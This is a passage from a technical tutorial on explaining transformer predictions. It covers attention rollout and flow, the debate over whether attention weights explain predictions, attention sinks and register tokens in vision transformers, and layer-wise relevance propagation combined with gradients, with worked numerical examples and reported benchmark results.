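*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) addresses the last of these problems by tracing the weights back to the input. Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another.

1. Average the attention matrices of all heads in layer $l$ to get one matrix $W_l$.
2. Add the identity matrix $I$ and halve the result:

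$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(W_l + I)$$

3. Multiply the matrices of all $L$ layers together, with the last layer on the left:

$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

4. Read the class token's row of $R$.

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, and halving makes the rows sum to one again.

Take a class token and two patches, in that order, and a model with two layers. In the first layer every token has the attention row $(0.2, 0.6, 0.2)$. Adding the identity and halving gives

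$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\\0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{bmatrix}$$

In the second layer the class token's row is $(0.2, 0.2, 0.6)$, which becomes $(0.6, 0.1, 0.3)$. The rollout row is then

$$(0.6,\ 0.1,\ 0.3)\,A_1 = (0.40,\ 0.35,\ 0.25)$$

Each entry is a sum over paths, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains. For patch 1 the sum is $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.35$, with one term for each token the information could have passed through. Patch 1 has a larger entry than patch 2, even though its attention weight in the last layer was only 0.2, against 0.6 for patch 2. Every token drew mostly on patch 1 in the first layer, so part of what the class token later took from patch 2's position had come from patch 1.

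Rollout uses no class scores, because it stops before the classifier computes them from the class token's final state. The row is therefore $(0.40, 0.35, 0.25)$ for "cat", for "dog" and for every other class. On a photograph of both animals, subtracting one class's map from the other's would give zero everywhere. Attention-based relevance propagation makes the map depend on the class by using gradients of the class score.

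Like raw attention, rollout ignores the value vectors and the small network that processes each token after attention. It also averages the heads, which assumes they all matter equally, and gives the old state and the incoming information a weight of one half each, which assumes those matter equally too, whatever their actual sizes.

Attention flow uses the same matrices $A_l$ but treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and computes how much could pass from a token in the last layer back to each input token. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, patch 1 gets $0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7$, patch 2 gets 0.5 and the class token 0.8. These happen to be in the same proportions as the rollout scores, but in deeper models paths share pipes and the proportions differ. Flow also takes much more computation. With $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and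 Zuidema put the computation at order $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow. For 12 layers and 197 tokens, the second figure is about 470,000 times the first. For this reason, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) includes rollout in its experiments but leaves out flow.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the model has to rely on "key" to predict a singular verb. They compared each map with two other rankings of the words, one from input gradients and one from replacing each word with an unknown-word token and recording the change in the correct answer's probability. They also compared the maps with gradients on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative. The figures are average rank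 correlations for the last layer.

| Map | Verb model, word replacement | Verb model, gradients | DistilBERT, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

On the verb model, rollout improves greatly on the last layer's raw attention, but raw attention in the first layer, where the tokens had not yet mixed much, already reached 0.69 on the word replacement test. On DistilBERT, the only pretrained model with reported correlations, all three maps are nearly useless as a guide to the gradients. That comparison used only 100 sentences, and gradients are an imperfect reference, but it gives little reason to trust rollout on larger models.

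Most language models that generate text add a further difficulty, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and flow then favour the beginning of the text, and they recommend correcting for how many tokens each position can see. The bias grows quickly with depth because the first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If a text has two tokens and the second always splits its attention equally between them, the second keeps three quarters of its share in each layer. After 12 layers, rollout assigns about 97 percent to the first token.

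### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known experiments on whether attention explains a prediction used recurrent networks, an older kind of model than the transformer. The network reads a text in both directions and produces one state per word, and a single attention layer passes a weighted average of these states to the classifier. There are no later attention layers to trace through, so the attention weights are more likely to explain the prediction than in a transformer.

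In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argue that for attention to explain a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving it to different words should change the prediction. On ten datasets or groups of tasks, covering classification, question answering and inference between sentences, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

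To test the other requirement, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and changed only the attention weights. One film review got a strongly negative score, with most of the attention on the word "waste". They found other weights, concentrated on "was", that gave practically the same score, and shuffling the original weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Many texts in every dataset had alternative weights that barely changed the output. The clearest exception was a set of hospital notes in which a few words reliably indicate diabetes. When the model had diagnosed diabetes, moving attention away from those words changed its answer.

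Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently ran a more lenient test. They tested only whether attention correctly ranks the inputs to the attention layer by importance, not how those inputs relate to the original words. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the model's decision changed. In models that attend to whole sentences, zeroing the weight of the most attended sentence usually had more effect than zeroing that of a random one. But in 84 to 90 percent of documents, depending on the dataset, neither changed the decision.

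One reason may be that several sentences in a document often point to the same answer. A further test therefore erased inputs cumulatively, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight usually needed fewer than ranking by the weights themselves. In every model with an encoder, which mixes information between words before attention, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

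Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's correlation results but object to the swapped weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned along with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, without using those parameters. That search has so much freedom that its success is unsurprising, and there may be no actual model that produces the weights it finds.

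They also checked whether the models needed attention. With equal weights on every word, the score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 (on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect), so shuffling the weights of such a model cannot reveal much. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention helped somewhat there.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to copy the original model's predictions while attending to different words. The models managed this, although their attention differed less from the original's than the patterns found in Jain and Wallace's search. On film reviews, one of these models matched the original's accuracy, and its attention differed from the original's by an average of 0.405, where the maximum is about 0.69.

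Finally, they used each model's attention weights to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights are highest on informative words, the simple network should predict well with them.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes notes | Anemia notes | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
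| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked better than those the simple network learned itself on all four datasets, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three. So trained attention is far from arbitrary. The test shows that the attended words are useful for the task, but not that the original model relied on them.

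Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace want a faithful account of why the model gave its answer. They argue that if the model would have given the same answer while attending to other words, we can't say it gave that answer because it attended to these ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides an explanation, though not necessarily the only one, and that a plausible account can be useful to people even when it isn't faithful. They agree that the adversarial attention weights should worry someone who wants the one true link between input and output. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) adds that an explanation can also be faithful without being plausible.

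I think Jain and Wallace's main warning survives in a weaker form.

A high attention weight on a word doesn't establish that the word caused the model's answer. In models that mix words before attending to them, weights are also a poor guide to what happens when a word is removed. But the test with the simple network contradicts the stronger claim that attention weights are meaningless. An adversary with the same outputs is also weaker evidence than it looks. It is a different model, so a description of how the original reaches its answer can be true even if the adversary reaches the same answer another way.

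None of these experiments used a transformer, and Serrano and Smith note that its form of attention might behave differently. Mixing tokens before attention, the likely cause of these problems, is more severe in a transformer, where every layer after the first attends to tokens that earlier layers have mixed. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a case in which a language model was told not to use a certain word. Where most failures occurred, attention at the moment of decision did not indicate whether the model would obey. The forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed, and "Do not" received 0.006 either way.

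Researchers still present attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does so for a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case. It cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument, but it also provides stronger evidence by removing the most attended sentences and checking whether the predictions change. *Order in the Court* (2021) recounts an objection from Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone should worry about making attention faithful when other methods already measure the importance of inputs directly.

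### Attention sinks

Some tokens receive large attention weights for reasons that have little to do with their content. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), Xiao and colleagues observed that the first few tokens of a text receive large weights across layers and heads, even when they carry no particular meaning, and called them attention sinks. The model still depends on these tokens. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) recounts that deleting their stored states makes the model's predictions sharply worse.

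Softmax offers a partial explanation. The weights in a row must sum to one, so a head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and weight on a token with a very short value vector adds little to the head's output. Clark and colleagues had suggested that attention to BERT's separator amounts to doing nothing, and the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found support this. In a left-to-right model, the first tokens are a convenient place for spare weight because every later token can attend to them. Xiao and colleagues also trained two small language models, one with a dedicated sink token at the start of every training text. That model concentrated its spare attention on the sink token and attended less to the other early tokens.

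In an attention map drawn over a prompt, a high weight on the first word is therefore weak evidence that the word mattered to the answer. Leaving that word out and rescaling the other weights makes them easier to see, but it doesn't show what the remaining words contributed.

### Background patches and register tokens

Vision transformers have attention sinks too, but every patch can attend to every other, so the sinks don't have to be at the start of the sequence. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that they often appear on uniform background patches. A raw attention map then shows a few bright dots on the sky or a wall and very little on the object.

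Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied these dots in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on unlabelled images. In the largest model, about 2 percent of the patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These long vectors appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens. The models correctly identified the patch's position from 41.7 percent of ordinary tokens but only 22.8 percent of long ones. Long tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but better for identifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, one long token gave 79.1 percent accuracy, compared with 17.1 percent for one ordinary token. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, a large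 collection of everyday photographs, at 69.0 to 65.8 percent. The researchers conclude that the network discards the contents of redundant patches and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

This makes a bright background patch in an attention map hard to interpret. The patch may be real evidence, such as the sofa a cat is lying on. But DINOv2 may also attend to a patch of sky to retrieve information about the bird that is stored at that position.

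Darcet and colleagues' remedy is to add a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input during training and discard them at the end. With registers, the long patch tokens disappeared and the attention maps became much cleaner. They also tried LOST, which uses a model's internal features to find objects without labels. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, registers raised its score from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 with DeiT-III, which learns from labels. With OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, the score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1. These scores measure how well the features locate objects, so they don't show that the cleaner attention maps are more faithful.

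The reproduction study *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that tokens with unusually long vectors tend to occur at redundant patches in the largest DINOv2 model, but it also found such tokens in the small version of DeiT-III. Darcet and colleagues had seen them only in the three largest of six sizes of DINOv2, though as early as the Base size in DeiT-III and OpenCLIP. The reproduction also found that some bright dots in the attention map of the second-largest DINOv2 model fell on tokens of normal length, so checking vector lengths is not enough to rule out misleading dots. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) instead uses the attention itself, flagging a patch as a sink when the class token attends to it more, on average, than to itself.

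Registers move the attention sinks but don't remove them, according to the 2026 survey. If the class token gives 70 percent of its attention to registers, a map of the patches shows only the other 30 percent, and rescaling the colours hides how much is missing. The missing part can matter because registers hold information about the image. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) uses register-like tokens from a trained vision transformer to help generate pictures. Rollout can trace the registers' attention back to the patches, but all its other assumptions still apply.

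Training with registers also produces a new model, so its attention maps don't explain the original one. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by finding the neurons that create the high-norm tokens and editing their activations. *OccamToken* (2026) describes this as redirecting the attention sink to a token added at inference. The edit leaves the weights unchanged but alters the computation, so anyone using the cleaner map to explain the original model should check that the class scores are also unchanged.

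## How does attention-based relevance propagation work?

Attention-based relevance propagation multiplies matrices across layers as rollout does, but it first weights each attention matrix by its effect on one class score, so the classes "cat" and "dog" get different maps. Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf introduced it in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Their method combines gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique that divides the output score among a network's units, layer by layer, back to the input. They later published a simpler version without LRP, which did about as well in their tests.

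### The basic rule of LRP

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output unit a relevance equal to the score $f(x)$. Each unit then hands its relevance down to the units that feed it, and the total has to stay the same at every layer:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

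This requirement is called conservation. It resembles the completeness property of Integrated Gradients, but it applies at every layer, not only at the input.

Conservation alone does not make a map meaningful. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a linear score of 4. Dividing the 4 in proportion to the absolute values of the contributions would give the inputs 3 and 1. These add up to 4, but the second input receives positive relevance even though it lowered the score. Bach and colleagues discuss this kind of division as a warning.

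Their basic rule keeps the signs. A unit $j$ computes a weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$ of its inputs $x_i$, where $b_j$ is a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through an activation function such as ReLU. The unit's relevance $R_j$ then goes to its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each. The activation function affects this sum only through the relevance each unit receives from the layers above, and does not appear in the rule itself.

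For example, a unit with inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 3 and −2, and no bias receives contributions of 6 and −2, so $z_j = 4$. If the unit has a relevance of 2, the first input receives $\tfrac{6}{4} \times 2 = 3$ and the second receives $-\tfrac{2}{4} \times 2 = -1$, which add up to 2.

The rule assigns very large relevances when the contributions nearly cancel. With a second weight of −5.9, the contributions are 6 and −5.9, their sum is 0.1, and the inputs receive 120 and −118. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small stabilizer $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as $z_j$, to the denominator. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the inputs receive 60 and −59. These values are still large, and their total drops from 2 to 1 because the stabilizer absorbs the rest. In the original example, the same stabilizer absorbs only about 2 percent. According to *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), a large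 $\varepsilon$ tends to leave only the most salient factors in the explanation.

Biases also absorb relevance, which goes no further because a bias has no inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes LRP as conserving relevance by construction. This is true of the basic rule without biases, but not of most versions in use. The taxonomy also notes that, under some rules, an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance.

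Bach and colleagues also propose handling positive and negative contributions separately, with an adjustable weight for each. If the weight for negative contributions is zero, relevance flows only along positive ones. In both examples above, the first input then receives the whole relevance of 2 and the second receives none. The shares now lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot become arbitrarily large, but the evidence against the class is lost.

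### What goes wrong in a transformer

These rules suit units that compute a function of a sum in which each term depends on one input, as units in fully connected and convolutional layers do. Several parts of a transformer either lack this form or have it in a way that causes numerical problems.

The usual form of the positive-only rule misses positive contributions from negative activations, because it multiplies the positive part of each activation by the positive part of its weight. This doesn't matter after a ReLU, whose output is never negative, but transformers typically use other functions, such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose output can be slightly negative. An activation of −0.1 with a weight of −5 contributes +0.5 to the next unit, but the rule treats the activation as zero and gives it no relevance. Chefer, Gur and Wolf solve this by checking the sign of the product instead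 of the signs of its factors. The basic rule doesn't have this problem, and Bach and colleagues also intended it for activation functions with negative outputs.

A residual connection adds an update to the old state, and the two can be large and have opposite signs. If the old state is 1,000, the update is −999 and the sum has a relevance of 1, the basic rule assigns them relevances of 1,000 and −999. These still sum to 1, so conservation holds, but they are useless, and a vision transformer with 12 layers has 24 of these additions in a row.

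An attention head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, both of which the model computes from the input. Suppose the product is $3 \times 4 = 12$ and has a relevance of 12. Setting either factor to zero would make the product zero, so a rule that considers each factor in turn credits each with the full 12, for a total of 24. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* proves that the same doubling occurs for products of whole matrices.

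**Layer normalization.** Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, found a further problem for those who propagate relevance as Input×Gradient. Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations therefore leaves the result practically unchanged, so the slope in that direction is almost zero and the relevance nearly vanishes:

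$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the activations before and after normalization, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, about one part in 100,000 of the relevance remains.

Ali and colleagues treat the divisor in layer normalization and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. This makes both steps linear, and no relevance flows through the attention weights. AttnLRP, a later method for language models, instead splits the relevance between the attention weights and the values they multiply, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains.

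### Using LRP to rank attention heads

In an earlier application of LRP to transformers, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) examined which attention heads matter for translation. They studied the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, which had six layers of eight heads. Starting from the highest logit for the next word, they passed relevance back only as far as the heads of a given layer. They scored each head by its share of the layer's relevance, averaged over all the words that the model generated for a set of sentences. This partial LRP ranks the heads but does not produce a relevance map of the input.

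In each layer a few heads received far more relevance than the others, and many of these had recognizable functions. Some attended to the neighbouring word, and others linked words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. In the first layer, the head with the most relevance put its largest weight on rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, that was the rarest word in the sentence 66 percent of the time, excluding sentences made up only of very common words. Rollout averages the heads, so it gives these heads the same weight as those that received little relevance.

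Voita and colleagues then checked the ranking by removing heads. They gave each head a learnable switch and continued training with a penalty for every head that stayed on. In an English–Russian model, they could remove 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lose only 0.15 points of BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100. Heads with recognizable functions were the last to be removed. This supports the ranking reasonably well, but the encoder kept learning during the removal, and some functions moved between heads. The result is therefore better evidence of how many heads the task needs than of what each head did in the original model.

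### Relevance combined with gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf propagate relevance through the whole transformer and use it to weight the attention matrices. The steps for an image classifier are as follows.

1. Choose a class. Give its output a relevance of 1 and every other output a relevance of 0.
2. Pass the relevance back through all the layers. Keep the part that reaches each head's attention matrix, $R_l^h$ for head $h$ of layer $l$, which has one number per attention weight.
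3. Backpropagate the class score to the same matrices. This gives a slope for every attention weight, $\nabla A_l^h$.
4. Multiply relevance and slope entry by entry, replace negative results by zero, average over the $H$ heads and add the identity matrix for the residual connection:

$$\bar{A}_l = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left(\nabla A_l^h \odot R_l^h\right)^+$$

5. Multiply the matrices of all $L$ layers, with the last layer on the left:

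$$C = \bar{A}_L\,\bar{A}_{L-1}\cdots\bar{A}_1$$

6. Take the class token's row of $C$, drop the class token's own entry, arrange the rest in the grid of patches and enlarge it to the size of the image.

Step 2 uses the positive-only rule, with the corrected sign check, in the linear layers. At residual additions and matrix products it needs the normalization that Chefer, Gur and Wolf designed for the problems described above. Let $T$ be the relevance that arrives from above, and let $T_u$ and $T_v$ be the totals that the two operands would receive without correction. The method rescales the first operand's relevance so that its total becomes

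$$T \cdot \frac{|T_u|}{|T_u| + |T_v|}$$

and the second operand gets the remainder. In a matrix product both uncorrected totals equal $T$, so each operand ends up with half. In the residual example, 1,000 and −999 turn into about 0.50 each.

The correction makes the relevance of the −999 update positive, even though the update lowered the sum, because the formula ignores the signs of the totals. It also doesn't fix individual entries that cancel within one operand. Suppose the old state has entries 1,000 and −999, and the update has −999 and 1,000. Adding them gives 1 in each position, and suppose each of these sums has a relevance of 1. The uncorrected relevances equal the activations, so they total 1 for each operand. These totals already add up to the required 2, so the normalization leaves the entries unchanged. The paper's proof guarantees only that the totals stay bounded, so individual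 relevances can still be very large.

Step 4 also breaks conservation. The pass that computes $R_l^h$ conserves total relevance, but step 4 then multiplies $R_l^h$ by gradients and discards negative values, so the final map does not sum to the class score.

### The version without LRP

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replace the relevance in step 4 with the attention weights themselves:

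$$\bar{A}_l = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left(\nabla A_l^h \odot A_l^h\right)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}_l R$$

The table $R$ starts as the identity matrix and is updated from the first layer to the last. For a model like the vision transformer, this gives the same kind of product as before, $(I + \bar{A}_L)\cdots(I + \bar{A}_1)$. Users only have to capture the attention matrices and their gradients, while LRP requires special code for every layer.

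Take a class token and two patches again, and suppose that the class token's attention row in the last layer is $(0.2, 0.2, 0.6)$. For the "cat" score, the slopes of these weights are $(0, 0.5, -0.5)$. The products are $(0, 0.1, -0.3)$, and removing the negative number leaves

$$(0,\ 0.1,\ 0)$$

Patch 2 receives the most attention, but its relevance is zero because more attention to it would lower the cat score. If the slopes for "dog" have the opposite signs, the result is $(0, 0, 0.3)$.

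In the single-head model of the previous section, the head's output goes straight to a linear classifier, so the slope of the score with respect to a patch's attention weight is the patch's "push". Multiplying the attention weight by this slope therefore gives the patch's exact contribution to the score. The method keeps the positive contributions and drops the negative ones. With more layers, the slope is only a local estimate.

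To see how the layers combine, suppose that in the first layer of a two-layer model, patch 2's token gives patch 1 an attention weight of 0.6, that the slope of this weight for "dog" is 0.2, and that every other product in the layer is zero or negative. Then $\bar{A}_1$ has a single non-zero entry, $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. The class token's row for "dog" is

$$(1,\ 0.3 \times 0.12,\ 0.3) = (1,\ 0.036,\ 0.3)$$

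The 1 comes from the identity matrix and is left out of the map. Patch 1 gets 0.036 because some of its information reached the class token through patch 2's position.

But each slope already measures an effect on the final score, so a path through two layers counts that effect twice. Doubling all the logits would leave the model's ranking of the classes unchanged, but it would double patch 2's entry to 0.6 and quadruple patch 1's to 0.144. The LRP version has the same flaw, since it multiplies by the same gradients. The proportions between patches in these maps therefore don't reliably measure their relative importance.

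Removing negative numbers before averaging the heads also distorts the map. If one head's product for a patch is 0.3 and another's is −0.3, the two effects cancel, but the map shows an average of 0.15.

### Models with two kinds of input

The simpler version also handles cross-attention, in which tokens of one kind attend to tokens of another. For example, a model that answers questions about pictures may have word tokens and image tokens. Chefer and colleagues keep a separate table for each combination: words to words, images to images, words to images and images to words. The first two tables start as identity matrices, and the last two start at zero because no information has passed between words and images yet.

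When words attend to the image, the method updates the words-to-images table with

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^\top\, \bar{A}\, \bar{R}^{ii}$$

where $t$ stands for text and $i$ for image. The factor $\bar{R}^{ii}$ traces each image token back to the image regions that had already fed into it, and $\bar{R}^{tt}$ does the corresponding job for the words. The bars mark a normalization. Multiplying by gradients makes the accumulated attention small compared with the identity matrix, so Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity, rescale each row to sum to one and add the identity back. A further update credits the words with information that returns to them by way of the image. The map of the picture is then the row of $R^{ti}$ that belongs to the token from which the model reads the answer.

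In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder processes the input and the decoder uses its output through cross-attention. Chefer and colleagues applied the method to DETR, an object detector whose decoder has one token for each object it may find. Each token has its own row in the relevance matrix, so each detected object gets its own relevance map.

Chefer and colleagues turned the DETR maps into outlines and compared them with labelled outlines in 5,000 photographs. The average precision was 13.1 for their method, 7.2 for the LRP version, 5.6 for raw attention, 2.3 for Grad-CAM and 0.1 for rollout. These scores are all low, even though the test was relaxed. It left out small objects and counted an outline as correct if the area it shared with the labelled outline was at least 20 percent of their combined area, instead of the usual 50. At a stricter threshold, the older methods scored barely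 above chance and the new method only two to three times chance. The older methods also had to be adapted because none was made for cross-attention, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

### Results on the vision transformer

In 2020 and 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf tested both versions on ViT-Base, the 12-layer vision transformer described earlier. They tested the simpler version mainly on DETR and two models that answer questions about pictures, and used ViT-Base only as an extra comparison with earlier work. In the perturbation tests, they masked between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels of ImageNet photographs and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A good map should give a small area when the highest-ranked pixels are masked first (the positive test) and a large area when the lowest-ranked pixels are masked first (the negative test). A segmentation test compared the maps with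 outlined objects in 4,276 images, measuring the shared area as a percentage of the combined area (mIoU).

| Method | Positive test (lower is better) | Negative test (higher is better) | Segmentation mIoU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP down to the pixels | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
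| Partial LRP, last layer | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Relevance with gradients | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Attention with gradients (no LRP) | 17.32 | 54.61 | not reported |

The two methods of Chefer, Gur and Wolf lead on every measure for which they have a score. They beat rollout by a wide margin at segmentation but by only about one point in the negative test. As with Grad-CAM, good overlap with objects isn't evidence that a map is faithful. Partial LRP, for example, beats rollout at segmentation but loses to it in the negative test.

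Plain LRP does very badly. Its positive and negative scores are almost equal, so masking its top-ranked pixels first reduced the model's performance hardly more than masking its bottom-ranked pixels first. Its ranking therefore carried almost no information about which pixels mattered for the model's performance. This is consistent with the problems with residual connections and products, although the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

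Grad-CAM's score depends on where it is attached, and studies differ in this choice. The classifier uses only the class token, so the gradients for all patch tokens are zero at the final layer's output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf instead treated the class token's attention rows in the last layer as feature maps, one per head. This gives Grad-CAM only 12 channels and makes it average the gradients over all patches. This averaging can put the evidence in the wrong place.

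Both versions can explain any class, so the researchers repeated the perturbation tests with maps for the correct class instead of the predicted one. The positive score improved from 17.03 to 16.04 for the LRP version and from 17.32 to 16.72 for the simpler version. The scores for plain and partial LRP barely changed, which suggests that most of the difference between classes comes from the gradients. The improvements are small, and the only direct evidence that the maps separate two objects in one photograph is a set of selected examples.

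For text, Chefer, Gur and Wolf fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative and compared the maps with passages that people had marked as supporting the verdict. The LRP version matched these passages best at every cut-off from 10 to 80 word pieces. They note that the comparison somewhat favours partial LRP, because partial LRP highlights both positive and negative words in a sentence and the annotators marked whole sentences. In one review, BERT had split "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the method assigned the two pieces to opposite verdicts. This may well reflect how the model processed the word, although an annotator would never mark it that way.

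#### Which parts of the method matter

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* also reports results with parts of the method changed or removed.

| Variant | Positive test | Negative test | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Attention weights in place of gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |
| Last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
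| One layer near the input only | 27.33 | 37.42 | 39.06 |

Using only the last layer works almost as well as the full method. Tracing the other 11 layers improves mIoU by about two points and the positive test result by one. This is a bit surprising, since the patch tokens have mixed a lot by the last layer. In these photographs, each token apparently still retains enough information about its own patch to locate the object.

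The last-layer variant uses the same layer as Grad-CAM, which reached only 40.82 mIoU. Much of the gap between them probably arises because the variant multiplies each entry by its own slope, as HiResCAM does, while Grad-CAM uses an average slope. The two methods also differ in other ways, including the variant's use of relevance.

LRP contributes very little. Removing it worsens the positive score by 0.29 and improves the negative score by 0.45. Chefer and colleagues conclude that LRP is unnecessary even for models with ordinary self-attention, and their results support this for ViT-Base.

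Some researchers have nevertheless tried to refine the LRP version. In *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, Song, Cui and colleagues (2024) let relevance pass only through heads that attend to a fixed relative position or follow a grammatical relation. They report gains of more than 3 percent in perturbation tests on text classification and 33 percent on a measure for question answering. But their filter has no category for heads that attend to rare words, and Voita and colleagues found that such a head was the most important one in the first layer. Filtering heads by type may therefore produce a cleaner map that omits something the model used.

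### What the method needs from a model

Both versions depend on three things that a standard vision transformer provides:

- **Softmax attention matrices that the user can read.** The method needs a full table of token-to-token weights from every head. ViT-Base's tables are easy to store, at about 39,000 numbers each, but with 10,000 tokens each table would have 100 million.
- **The gradient of the chosen score with respect to those matrices.** This requires white-box access and a backward pass for each class or output that one wants to explain.
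- **A token from which the model reads its output.** The map is that token's row. If a model averages all its patch tokens before classifying, there is no such row, and the user has to decide how to combine the rows of all the patches.

The LRP version also needs a propagation rule for every operation in the network, so it may not work with a new type of layer until someone writes a rule for it. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to reduce this work by passing relevance along the graph of basic operations that software such as PyTorch already records for computing gradients.

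## How is relevance traced through a large language model?

A large language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text and runs again on the longer text. A twenty-token answer therefore comes from twenty predictions. An attribution map explains a single number, so the user first has to choose which number to explain.

### Choosing what to explain

A text-generating model has no class token. It predicts each token from the final state of the token before it, so the first prediction after a prompt uses the prompt's last token. With the attention-based methods of the previous section, the relevance map is the row for the token used to make the prediction, and it covers only that token and the ones before it.

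An explanation usually targets the logit of the token that the model chose. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA 2 a passage about Mount Everest, a question about how high an expedition had climbed in 1922, and the start of an answer: "the 1922 expedition reached 8,". They then explained the logit of the next token, "3". The start of the answer is part of the input, so its words can receive relevance too.

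For answers with several tokens, one can add up the tokens' relevance maps. Mixtral 8x7B answers in full sentences, so Achtibat and colleagues picked out the tokens that made up the correct answer and summed their maps. For Flan-T5, which usually gives the bare answer, they explained only the first token. Computing the summed map takes just one backward pass, because LRP is linear in the relevance it starts with and can start at all the chosen positions at once. Each position starts with its own logit, so tokens with high logits count for more.

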